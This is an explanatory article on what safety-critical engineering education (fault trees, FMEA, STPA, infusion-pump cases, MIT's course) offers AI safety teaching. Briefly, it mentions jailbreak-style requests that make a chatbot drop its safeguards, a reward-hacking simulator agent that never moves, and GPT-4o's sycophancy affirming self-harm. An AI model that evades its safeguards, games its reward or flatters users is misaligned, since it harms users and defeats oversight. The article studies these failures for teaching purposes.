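# Teaching AI safety in computer science courses: what safety-critical engineering education offers

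## Why compare AI safety teaching with safety-critical engineering?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing AI systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or pursuit of the wrong objective. It is a new subject to teach. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in May 2026 to discuss its research priorities. The resulting document, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), still calls the evaluation of AI systems an immature field. Aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and chemical engineering have trained people for much longer to look for dangers in a machine before it hurts anyone. Computer science lecturers might reasonably ask which of those fields' habits and methods students could use on AI systems, and which would mislead them.

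An engineering discipline is safety-critical when wrong behavior by the systems it builds can kill or injure people or damage their surroundings. *Safety Engineering*, Fort Hays State University's notes for a software engineering course, includes aircraft control, chemical process control and car braking among its examples. Engineers in these fields also have to argue that a system is safe enough before the public is exposed to it, and a regulator may ask for the evidence.

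Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, date safety engineering to around the Second World War, when military operators realised that avoidable design flaws were behind many of their losses. The older approach, nicknamed "fly-fix-fly", was to wait for an accident and then correct its cause. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that this is no longer enough on its own, because a spacecraft that may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build can be lost in a few minutes.

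### The vocabulary, using one car

A car following a lorry on a motorway is enough to introduce the terms that safety engineers use.

A loss is an outcome that someone affected by a system wants to avoid. Here the obvious one is an injured driver, but a dented lorry and a late delivery are losses too. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) include damage to reputation and leaks of sensitive information, provided that someone with a stake in the system finds them unacceptable. On that reading, unfair treatment of a loan applicant is also a loss.

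A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. A car following a lorry is in a hazardous state when it is too close to stop if the lorry brakes hard. Usually the lorry does not brake hard and nothing happens, which is why people tolerate hazards for years. Leveson and Thomas add two tests. First, the state must be one that the designers never want. Driving at speed can end in a crash, but it is not a hazard because the car is meant to do it. Second, the state must be at least partly within the designers' control. They can influence the gap between the vehicles, even though they cannot control the lorry driver.

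A failure mode is a way in which a component or system can fail to do what is needed, such as a brake hose leaking fluid. Beginners often write "brake failure" where they should write a hazard, which the handbook lists as a common mistake. A car with perfect brakes can still be too close to a lorry because of fog or a distracted driver, and an analyst who began with the brakes might never consider those causes.

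Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often the hazard arises and how often it then leads to an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car follows too closely on one trip in ten, and that one such trip in 100,000 ends in a collision. The probability of a collision from this cause is then 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million trips. Driver training lowers the first number and automatic braking lowers the second. A seat belt makes the collision less severe without changing either number. Real figures are harder to get, and according to the Fort Hays State University notes, hazard probabilities "tend to be arbitrary".

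Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes, made before an accident happens. For the car, an analyst would list the ways the gap could become too short and ask what in the vehicle, the driver or the road might cause each one. Fault tree analysis (FTA), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are three ways of organising the search. None of them can guarantee a full list of future accidents, but *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety in complex systems, claims that thorough analysis can prevent whole classes of them. One of its examples is connectors shaped so that each fits only its correct match, which prevents crossed wires without the designer having to foresee each mistake a technician might make.

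Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety. If a test driver reports soft brakes a week before a car's launch, her manager's decision to delay the launch or keep to the schedule reflects that culture. *System Safety Literacy and Multidisciplinary Engineering Education* (Pendley and Saleh, 2011) reports that the idea became prominent after the Chernobyl disaster, when the International Atomic Energy Agency named poor safety culture at the plant as the primary cause.

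A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a carmaker might argue that its car stops within a certain distance on wet and dry roads, and support this with track tests and an analysis of what happens when one brake circuit leaks. The argument would not apply to icy roads.

Students who read both literatures will find these words used with somewhat different meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. By that definition, driving would itself be a hazard, which the handbook's definition rules out.

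### Safety is not reliability

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned events with unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the lorry ahead, an accident has happened even though the brakes met their requirements. Engineers regularly treat reliability and safety as the same thing because they sound similar.

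The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how a part can work to specification and still cause harm. As the landing legs unfolded during the descent, their movement produced spurious signals, which was expected. The software engineers had learned that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface, and it crashed. The legs and software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact. Sturdier legs or more dependable software would not have helped.

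The opposite case is a part that fails harmlessly. Many heavy lorries use compressed air to hold their parking brakes off, so if the air leaks away, strong springs clamp the brakes on. A lorry that loses its air overnight in the yard is unreliable, because it cannot move and the morning's deliveries are late, but nobody gets hurt. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, although the label depends on the circumstances, since a lorry that stops suddenly in a motorway lane endangers whoever is behind it.

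Engineers sometimes have to trade one property against the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

Much of programmers' training is about reliability, which means making code meet its specification and pass its tests. But safety often requires that something never happen, and no finite number of passed tests can show that it never will.

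### What a learned system is, and how it goes wrong

Suppose the car's maker now adds a camera, with software that brakes for pedestrians. This will almost certainly be a learned system, meaning software that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

In outline, developers train the system by first collecting many pictures and marking which ones contain pedestrians. They set up a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units, with an adjustable number, or weight, on each connection between units. For each picture, the network produces a guess, and when the guess is wrong, the training algorithm changes the weights a little to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as faces or whole objects. The developers choose the data, the layout of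 the network and the measure of error, but they do not write down what a pedestrian looks like, so the finished program has no line where a colleague could check it.

Developers build chatbots by the same process on a far larger scale. A model first learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine it, often by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even the people who build such models often find it hard to predict how and why they come to behave as they do.

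The main kinds of failure are these, with invented examples from the same car:

- Wrong objective: the developers train the system to minimise drivers' complaints about needless braking, and it brakes too seldom.
- Distribution shift: a camera system trained on footage from a dry climate meets snow.
- Confident falsehood: a chatbot in the dashboard states a wrong tyre pressure as firmly as a right one (the usual term is "hallucination").
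- Learned bias: the training pictures include few wheelchair users, and the system detects them less often.
- Hostile inputs: someone puts stickers on a road sign to fool the camera, or words a request so that the chatbot drops its safeguards.
- Reward hacking: software that earns points in a simulator for avoiding collisions learns never to pull away.

The categories overlap. A badly chosen measure can produce both the first and the last, which differ mostly in whether the emphasis is on what the developers asked for or on how the system scored well without doing the task.

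Real AI systems have these problems too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 ways round the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. It also describes how, in April 2025, OpenAI's testing reportedly failed to detect that its model GPT-4o had become so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. That account mentions no broken component, and in this respect the failure is more like the Mars lander's than the leaking brake hose.

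### Why computer science students need more than users do

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. For the driver, it might mean knowing that the pedestrian camera can miss someone in snow, and watching the road accordingly. For computer science students, it includes building such systems, which demands much more. The people who build a system have to decide whether to collect footage of snow, how to test the result, whether to release it and with what stated limits, and what to monitor afterwards. When many products rely on the same underlying model, a poor decision about that model can also cause a fault in all of them.

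The argument that programmers need safety training goes back decades. In *Software Safety*, a curriculum module for software engineers, Leveson (1987) wrote of a "desperate need" for people who understood safety and noted that few classes existed. One reason for the need was that software had begun to replace physical devices that prevented accidents, such as interlocks. Another was that software is dangerous only as part of a larger system, so the people who write it have to be able to work with the engineers responsible for the whole system.

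She thought that how much software engineers needed to learn depended on their role. All of them should appreciate the problem. Those working on a safety-critical project should also know something of the analysis methods and be able to build in the protective designs, and those responsible for the project's safety must be able to carry out the analysis themselves. One suggested exercise gives students Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and asks them to turn the laws into requirements for an actual robot and its software. The exercise is still relevant because students who attempt it soon encounter the wrong-objective problem.

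### The case for the comparison, and the doubt

The case for learning from older fields rests on the idea that accidents have similar causes even when the machines are very different. Pendley and Saleh, who were at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Saleh taught a course on accidents, see a "conceptual sameness" across industries, in which technical flaws combine with operating errors, poor management and weak regulation. If they are right, a student who has analyzed a refinery explosion has learned something useful in other fields. They want to pass on the memory of past accidents, as bridge design courses did when the effect of wind became a standard topic after the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge collapsed in 1940. They also want students who think of a new design to think immediately of new ways it could fail. They expect only a modest effect, which they call "one small step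 towards accident prevention".

There seems to be room for such teaching. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that structured methods of anticipating harm are common in nuclear safety and flight control but not yet in AI risk assessment. It adds that established AI safety techniques could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and it wants research into why organisations did not apply them. That is a question about safety culture, which the older fields already teach.

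The doubt concerns the methods themselves, which were developed for machines that people designed part by part to a specification. *Engineering a Safer World* says that without requirements, stated or assumed, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. Nobody has a complete written requirement for recognising a pedestrian, let alone for giving good advice. The book also describes a discouraging precedent. The boilers of high-pressure steam engines often exploded in the early nineteenth century, and adding safety devices did not solve the problem, because engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler.

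Evidence from people who build or review learned systems is mixed. In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies and showed them FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that the methods could give useful structure to the assessment of social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The practitioners were giving first impressions, and most were researchers, advisers or managers who already specialised in such risks; only two were engineers. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Both studies dealt with the needs of people already in the job, not with how students get on with the methods.

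## How are students taught to find hazards, and how well do they do it?

The differences between FTA, FMEA and STPA are easiest to see on a single machine, and a hospital infusion pump is a good example. It delivers a drug to a patient at a rate a nurse sets, and delivering it too fast can kill. Students also have plenty of public material to work with. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, lists dozens of pump hazards and their possible causes in its 2014 guidance to manufacturers. Lecturers can get a sample hazard analysis of a generic pain pump through the project behind FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research*, and at least one university course has the University of Minnesota's *Infusion Pump Requirements* (2012) among its files.

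The software in this example pump calculates how fast the drug should flow and drives a motor accordingly. A flow sensor measures the actual flow rate, and the software speeds the motor up if the reading is too low. An alarm with its own flow detector sounds and stops the motor if the drug flows faster than the calculated rate. All the probabilities and scores for this pump are invented, and the probabilities are per infusion.

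### Fault tree analysis

In fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst puts the event to avoid, called the "top event", at the top of the page and keeps asking what could cause it. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers used it on a ballistic missile in the 1960s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has taught a course on it since 1975. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote the course textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), after more than 200 staff and contractors had taken the course.

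Here the top event is "pump delivers too much drug". One possible cause is that the software calculates too high a rate. The alarm is no help against this, because it compares the flow with the calculated rate and the two agree. Another possibility is that the flow sensor reads too low, so the motor speeds up, and the alarm fails as well. Written out, the tree looks like this:

```
Pump delivers too much drug
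  OR
   |-- Software calculates too high a rate     (10⁻⁴)
   |-- AND
        |-- Flow sensor reads too low          (10⁻³)
        |-- Alarm fails                        (10⁻²)
```

The OR and AND are gates. An OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. The three events with probabilities are basic events, which the analyst has decided not to break down further. That decision is a matter of judgement. The software error could have its own tree, with branches for a corrupted data store and the wrong drug library, both of which are on the FDA's list.

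A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets: {software error} and {sensor failure, alarm failure}. The set {software error, sensor failure} also produces an overdose, but it is not minimal because the software error alone is enough. Before they calculate anything, students can see, for example, that a minimal cut set with one member means a single fault can hurt the patient.

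If the basic events are independent, the probabilities follow from the gates:

P(sensor and alarm both fail) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

P(too much drug) = 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ − (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

That is about one infusion in 9,000. The subtraction avoids double-counting infusions in which both branches occur, and is small enough to ignore here. The result also shows where to spend money. An alarm ten times as reliable would lower the total by only about 8 per cent, whereas halving the rate of software errors would lower it by about 45 per cent.

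NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

They can also be wrong, and the AND gate is the likeliest place for a mistake. Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻² is correct only if a sensor failure makes an alarm failure no more likely. The FDA, however, includes sensor failure among the causes of a failure to alarm. Suppose the manufacturer saves money by removing the alarm's own detector and connecting the alarm to the flow sensor. When that sensor reads too low, the motor speeds up, and the alarm, which depends on the same false reading, stays silent. Given a sensor failure, the probability of an alarm failure is now 1 instead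 of 10⁻²:

P(too much drug) ≈ 10⁻⁴ + (10⁻³ × 1) = 1.1 × 10⁻³

The overdose has become ten times as likely, although every component is as reliable as before. {Sensor failure} is now a minimal cut set by itself, and the AND gate gives no protection.

Engineers call this a common cause failure, and the cause can be an event as well as a shared part. If fluid leaks into the case in one infusion in 10,000 and disables both the sensor and the separate alarm, the analyst adds the leak as another input to the OR gate, and the total rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two processors, either of which can keep it running, and one power supply that feeds both. In their diagram the power supply appears once under each processor. A student who treats the two appearances as separate events will multiply the probability of a power failure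 by itself and turn one in a thousand into one in a million. AND gates produce most of the reassuringly small numbers in a fault tree, so students need to check each one for shared power, wiring, code or maintenance staff. Two learned systems trained on the same data may also fail in the same situations.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA goes in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and works up to the effect on the whole system. The result is a table, usually with three scores per row: how bad the effect would be (severity), how often the failure is likely to occur (occurrence), and how likely it is to escape the existing checks (detection). The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, or RPN, and teams deal with the highest numbers first.

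Two rows for the pump might look like this, with each score running from 1 to 5 and 5 always the worst:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor | Reads too low | Motor speeds up and the patient gets an overdose | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Alarm | Sounds when the flow is normal | Motor stops and the patient gets the drug late | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

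By RPN, an occasional overdose and a frequent delay are equally urgent. Few nurses would agree.

The standard objection to the RPN is that it multiplies ranks, which give an order but not amounts. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so it is unclear what the product measures. The distortion can be large. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used an occurrence scale for a car's collision avoidance system in which rank 1 stands for a probability of 0.01 per cent and rank 5 for 50 per cent. Going from 1 to 5 therefore makes the failure 5,000 times as likely but raises the RPN only fivefold.

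Their detection scale also reverses the usual one, giving 5 to a cause that existing controls will very probably catch. If the team scored the pump on that scale, the sensor would stay at 30, but the false alarm would rise to 60 because its detection score would change from 2 to 4. The false alarm would then look twice as urgent as the sensor, even though it is easier to catch. A lecturer can get most of the table's value without the multiplication by having students look at the severe effects first, whatever their RPN. Sulaman and colleagues mention an extension of FMEA that ranks failure modes by severity.

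Another limitation of FMEA, which matters more for software, is that each row covers only one cause. The FDA warns that nuisance alarms lead people to ignore alarms, so a nurse who has heard the pump's alarm all morning may restart the pump without looking when the sensor really has failed. The table includes both failures, but no row combines them. Sulaman and colleagues suggest FTA as a complement for this reason. They also point out that software components often behave incorrectly rather than fail in the traditional sense, which leaves a student unsure what to write in the "failure mode" column.

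### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In STPA, the analyst describes who or what controls the system and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, rather than starting from a component or a single event. The *STPA Handbook* divides the work into four steps: define the purpose, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and build loss scenarios.

Defining the purpose means writing down losses and hazards. For the pump, it is enough to start with one loss, the death or injury of a patient. The corresponding hazard is that the patient receives the drug faster than prescribed. The handbook tells beginners to keep the word "unsafe" out of hazards. They are tempted to write "the pump operates unsafely", which only restates the question. The handbook also suggests combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Reversing the hazard gives a safety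 constraint, that the patient must not receive the drug faster than prescribed. A further constraint is that if this happens anyway, someone or something must notice and stop the flow.

The next step is the control structure, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. A doctor prescribes the drug, a pharmacist prepares the bag and prints a label, a nurse reads the label and sets the rate, and the software drives the motor. For feedback, the sensor reading goes to the software, the display and alarm inform the nurse, and the patient's condition informs both nurse and doctor. The diagram shows who or what can give each command and what feedback they receive. It does not show wiring, and including a command does not mean that it will be obeyed.

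Every controller in the diagram, whether a person or a program, has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. The software's model is a few stored values, such as the current flow, and the nurse's is what she believes about the drug, the patient and the pump. Accidents often begin when a process model doesn't match the facts. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to find a problem. For example, if the patient goes home with a portable pump, the nurse no longer sees the display, so the diagram loses a line of feedback.

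The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- Someone does not give it: the nurse does not stop the pump when the patient shows signs of an overdose.
- Someone gives it in the wrong situation or the wrong amount: the nurse starts the pump at 28.8 millilitres an hour when the prescription is for 1.2.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order: the nurse starts a second dose before the first has taken full effect.
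- It lasts too long or stops too soon: the software keeps the motor running after the prescribed volume has gone in.

Each entry has to include the context that makes the command dangerous. "The nurse starts the pump, causing an overdose" is a typical beginner's mistake because it gives the result but not the context. Nurses are supposed to start the pump, so without a context there is nothing to prevent. According to the handbook, the four types are provably complete, but a student can still overlook a context.

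STPA treats safeguards differently from a fault tree. In the tree, the separate alarm made overdoses from a bad sensor a hundred times less likely. An STPA analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even when there is an alarm, because the alarm might fail. STPA also gives no probabilities. Analysts can rank their findings by the losses involved, but they cannot use STPA alone to estimate that an overdose will happen once in 9,000 infusions.

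The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, such as why a nurse would enter 28.8 instead of 1.2. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) describes the real case behind this example, in which a 43-year-old cancer patient received a four-day dose of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in four hours on 31 July 2006. She died three weeks later. *Example of the infusion pump*, a web page about the case, gives the two rates. The explanation involves their units, because 28.8 millilitres a day is the same as 1.2 millilitres an hour, and the pharmacy label included a figure in millilitres per 24 hours.

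In a loss scenario based on this, the nurse might read the daily figure on the label, mistake it for the hourly rate, and enter it. The pump accepts the number and delivers the drug at that rate. The patient then goes home, where nobody compares the flow with the prescription. This can happen without any part of the pump failing. The sensor reads correctly, and the alarm does not sound because the drug is flowing at the rate the nurse set.

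ISMP Canada, a non-profit organisation for medication safety, identified 16 causal factors, including the design of the order, the label and the devices, and found that none of them alone had caused the death. It also found seven similar cases, all fatal. Its recommendations included pumps that refuse an excessive rate, which it compared to cars that cannot be put into gear unless the driver's foot is on the brake. The cancer institute removed the daily figure from its labels. It also began keeping patients for an hour after the infusion started so that a nurse could make a third independent check of the order and the settings. In STPA's terms, this restores some of the missing feedback. But if each checker works from the same confusing label, they could all make the same mistake, and a third check may add little.

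Similar scenarios occur with infusion pumps. PSQH's *Unintended Consequences of Smart Pumps* describes a nurse who gave a patient too much fentanyl, a strong painkiller. She thought the pump still offered only one option, and unknowingly chose a mode meant for anaesthetists, in which the dose was per kilogram of body weight per hour instead of per hour. For a 70-kilogram patient, the same number would mean 70 times the dose. The nurse's patient recovered quickly. In *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software*, Masci looked for common design errors in the software for typing numbers into a generic infusion pump. If such software ignored the decimal point in 1.2 without warning, for example, the pump would run at 12.

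STPA analysts also look for cases in which the command is right but the result is wrong, which can happen even when nothing is broken. The FDA notes that if a pump sits much higher than the point where the drug enters the body, gravity can pull the drug through. The patient can then get more than the 1.2 millilitres an hour that the software commanded.

An experienced engineer could have put all of this in a fault tree. "Nurse enters wrong rate" is a valid basic event, and the FDA includes wrong settings in its list of use errors. But a student who starts from components has to think of the nurse unprompted, whereas the STPA diagram includes the nurse from the beginning. Whether this prompting helps beginners find more hazards has to be tested by experiment.

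### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested how well students at the University of Stuttgart find hazards. In the winter semester of 2014/15, they recruited 16 master's students in information technology and five final-year bachelor's students in aerospace, mechanical and software engineering. All had worked with embedded software, which is built into machines, but rated their experience of safety analysis as low. Five of the 21 knew fault tree analysis (FTA) or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from their studies.

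The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group heard a one-hour lecture on safety engineering and then used all three methods, each on a different system. The systems, from least to most complex, were a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. For each method, a different group worked on each system, so neither an easy system nor a strong group would favour one method overall.

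Before each task, the group trained in the method for two hours, with half an hour of theory and the rest practical exercises. They then had two hours for the analysis. They worked on paper so that the quality of software tools would not affect the result, and finished by merging their individual lists into one group report. The students did not know the hypotheses and were not graded.

The students had to write software safety requirements, such as a rule that the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured how many requirements each method yielded, which they called recall, and how many different types, which they called coverage. The types included missing input, wrong output and missing feedback.

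Recall = requirements reported with one method ÷ requirements reported with all methods

Coverage = types of requirement reported with one method ÷ types reported with all methods

The results were:

| | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Median coverage | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean coverage | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

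(The researchers call the coverage medians means in their text.) On average, students using STPA reported nearly twice as many requirements as those using FTA and about a third more than those using FMEA. All three differences in recall were statistically significant, though the one between FMEA and FTA only barely (p = 0.044). STPA took significantly longer than FTA or FMEA.

In machine learning, "recall" normally means the share of the correct answers that a system finds. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no list of correct answers, so they calculated recall by dividing by all the requirements the student groups had reported between them. A requirement that every group missed therefore does not lower any score. The three mean scores also add up to exactly 1, so they behave like shares of one total. Three equally good methods would have scored 0.333 each, and a score of 0.443 does not mean that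 students found 44 per cent of the requirements the system needed.

The measures also seem to have favoured STPA. Reversing an unsafe control action in STPA gives a requirement almost automatically, while a fault tree ends in causes that somebody still has to rewrite as requirements. The researchers took some of their types from a list of control flaws in *Engineering a Safer World*, where Leveson set out the theory behind STPA. They did the sorting themselves, knowing what they expected to find. They also counted requirements without weighting them by importance, so a trivial one counted as much as one that would prevent a crash.

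Abdulkhaleq and Wagner called FTA and FMEA more efficient than STPA because they took less time. But STPA had the highest ratio of mean recall to mean time, about 10 per cent above FMEA and 45 per cent above FTA. The STPA groups used an average of 116 of their 120 minutes, so they may have stopped because the session was over.

After each task the students filled in a 12-item questionnaire about how applicable, understandable and easy to use the method was. In the paper's tests, they rated STPA as significantly more applicable to software than FMEA (p = 0.003). The discussion and conclusion both report this, but the abstract reports no significant difference on any of the three measures. The methods did not differ significantly in understandability or ease of use. When asked whether the notation was easy to understand, students most often answered "strongly agree" for fault trees and FMEA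 tables and "neither agree nor disagree" for STPA. "Strongly agree" was also the most common response to whether FMEA was easy to learn. The understandability score for FMEA is less reliable than the other scores because the answers used to calculate it were barely consistent with one another. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency, was 0.30, and the usual minimum is 0.70.

The study had 21 students, but for recall and coverage the sample is really nine reports, three per method, because each group handed in one report per task. With so few reports, the individual recall scores can be worked out from the published means, medians and standard deviations. They are about 0.40, 0.46 and 0.47 for STPA, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36 for FMEA, and 0.18, 0.21 and 0.30 for FTA. The lowest STPA score is above the highest score for either of the other methods, so STPA came first on every system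 and every group did best with it. This makes it fairly believable that STPA led to higher recall. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and with one report per combination, nobody can tell whether a particular group happened to suit a particular system and method. Each task also came straight after its training, so the results don't show how much the students would have remembered a term later.

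The result still suggests that students with some experience of embedded software can produce a usable first analysis after a short introduction, and that STPA's less familiar diagrams do not put them off. However, Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that students need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. He has also reworked the last step of STPA, partly to give more guidance to newcomers who get stuck (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*). The students in Stuttgart used the older version.

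### Other comparisons of the methods

Small samples are common in this kind of research. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe earlier experiments that compared varieties of fault tree. Jung and colleagues tested seven academic staff working towards doctorates and then 11 experts from industry. Mouaffo and colleagues ran one experiment with 14 students and researchers and another with 27 students. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier experiment that compared FTA, FMEA and STPA, and they planned a further study with professional safety analysts.

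Most other evidence comes from experts who apply two methods to the same system and compare the results. Leveson and colleagues did this in 2014 with an aircraft wheel brake, the worked example in the aviation safety guideline ARP 4761. They reported using STPA to find hazards that the guideline's process had missed, particularly hazards involving software, people and operations. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) agreed that the traditional methods were not good enough. He accepted that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalizing from it. An example in a guideline is meant to explain a procedure, and engineers certifying a real aircraft might have looked harder for hazards.

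Teikari, who reviewed the methods for nuclear control systems in the same year, found that practical experience with STPA had been very positive so far and that STPA had sometimes revealed faults that older methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, in this case over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider what would happen if each of a system's functions failed.

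Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results. They applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if there is no response, and compared the results with an STPA analysis of the same system from an earlier study. This was a qualitative case study by researchers, one of whom had practical experience of large-scale system development, so it does not directly contradict the Stuttgart experiment. People who already know how software goes wrong may find the same hazards whichever method they use, while beginners may depend more on the method's prompts. If so, the choice of method matters more in a classroom than in a company. This explanation is only a guess, and testing it would take an experiment with both students and professionals, scored against a list of hazards that independent experts had agreed on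 beforehand.

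## How do aviation, nuclear and medical device courses teach students to reason about failure?

The students in the Stuttgart experiment spent about half a day on each method. Some universities teach safety engineering for a whole semester, and employers in aviation and nuclear power train people throughout their careers. University courses mostly prepare engineers to design and analyse systems, and lecturers grade students on exams, written work and projects. Job training prepares pilots and operators to run systems that other people designed. Most of the large evaluations concern job training, so they are only indirect evidence about what works in university courses.

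### Leveson's course at MIT

Nancy Leveson's course on system safety grew out of a software engineering class in which she asked students how they would handle ethical dilemmas at work. After moving to an aerospace department, she turned it into a semester-long course on building and operating safer systems. Leveson reports in *Ethics and Engineering for Safety* that more than 400 students had taken it by 2016.

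The course starts with accidents and teaches methods later. In the 2012 version, MIT students began with a video about the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. At the second of 26 meetings, they presented the causes they had found, and Leveson lectured on hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once you know how something ended, that the people involved should have seen it coming. In a later assignment in MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety* (2016), students looked for at least two instances of this bias in a report on a tank that overflowed. A sentence such as "the operator should have noticed the rising level" could count if the operator had no reason at the time to suspect the gauge.

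Students next learned basic techniques for safe design and took the first exam before starting hazard analysis. One meeting covered FTA, and another covered both FMEA and HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry. The next five covered systems theory and Leveson's own method, STPA. After a second exam, the remaining meetings were about using STPA in design, human factors, operations and management. A lecturer who thought the older methods deserved more time could keep the order and give them more meetings.

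Teaching accident analysis before hazard analysis makes sense for beginners. Students who have just argued about why two aircraft collided know that the causes may include a controller's workload or a company's staffing, so they are less likely to fill a hazard analysis with component failures. The 2016 course opened with a film about a chemical plant accident and the question of whether the accident had a "root cause" at all. The graduate version on MIT OpenCourseWare also includes an exercise in which students think of a system that is reliable but not safe, which tests whether they understand the difference or have only memorised the textbook's examples.

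The project came to count for more of the grade. In 2012, it was worth a sixth, as was each of the two exams, and 13 homework assignments made up the other half. By 2016, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, the project counted for 40 per cent of an undergraduate's grade, three assignments together for 30 per cent, and a take-home exam for the other 30.

For the project, students work on a real system. Leveson lists power grids, self-driving features in cars, drones, manufacturing robots, medical devices and Iceland's blood bank among the topics from a single semester. Students have to apply both engineering and ethical principles to how the system is designed, who oversees it and how people operate it. Although the course is taught in an aerospace department, most of these topics would also fit in a computer science department.

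Leveson teaches ethics as part of the course rather than as a separate subject. Early on, students read about cases such as the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. They then write down who they think is responsible for safety (the individual engineer, managers, shareholders or regulators), what level of risk is acceptable, and whether anyone can measure lives and money on the same scale. They compare answers in small groups, and sometimes Leveson stages a debate. Students return to these questions in the project, where they apply them to an actual design and the particular people it could hurt.

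These questions have no right answers, which makes them awkward to grade. Leveson promises in one syllabus to grade students on the depth of their thinking, not on whether they agree with her. She admits that this is subjective and that grades will probably depend on whether students hand in the work on time and have visibly thought about it. That seems fair to the students, but it makes a good grade weak evidence that someone can find hazards.

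Other evidence about the course is also limited. Students rate it highly, and the class had grown to more than 50 even though it satisfied no degree requirement. But the students who chose it were probably already interested in safety. Leveson does not compare them with similar students who did not take the course, or report what they did at work after graduating.

### Training crews to speak up

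Airlines and armed forces have studied their own training more closely, particularly crew resource management (CRM). CRM teaches crews to use everyone's knowledge, so that a co-pilot who thinks the captain is descending too early says so, and the captain listens. The US Navy introduced CRM in the late 1980s and bases it on seven skills: decision making, adaptability, situational awareness, mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Every naval aviator has classroom training once a year, and an instructor assesses them during a real or simulated flight.

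Researchers usually judge such training on four levels, which they take from the training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick:

- Reactions: did people like the training or find it useful?
- Learning: did their knowledge or attitudes change?
- Behaviour: do they act differently on the job or in a realistic simulation?
- Organisation: did results such as the accident rate improve?

Each level is harder to measure than the one before. Leveson's course evaluations measure the first level, and her exams and projects measure the second.

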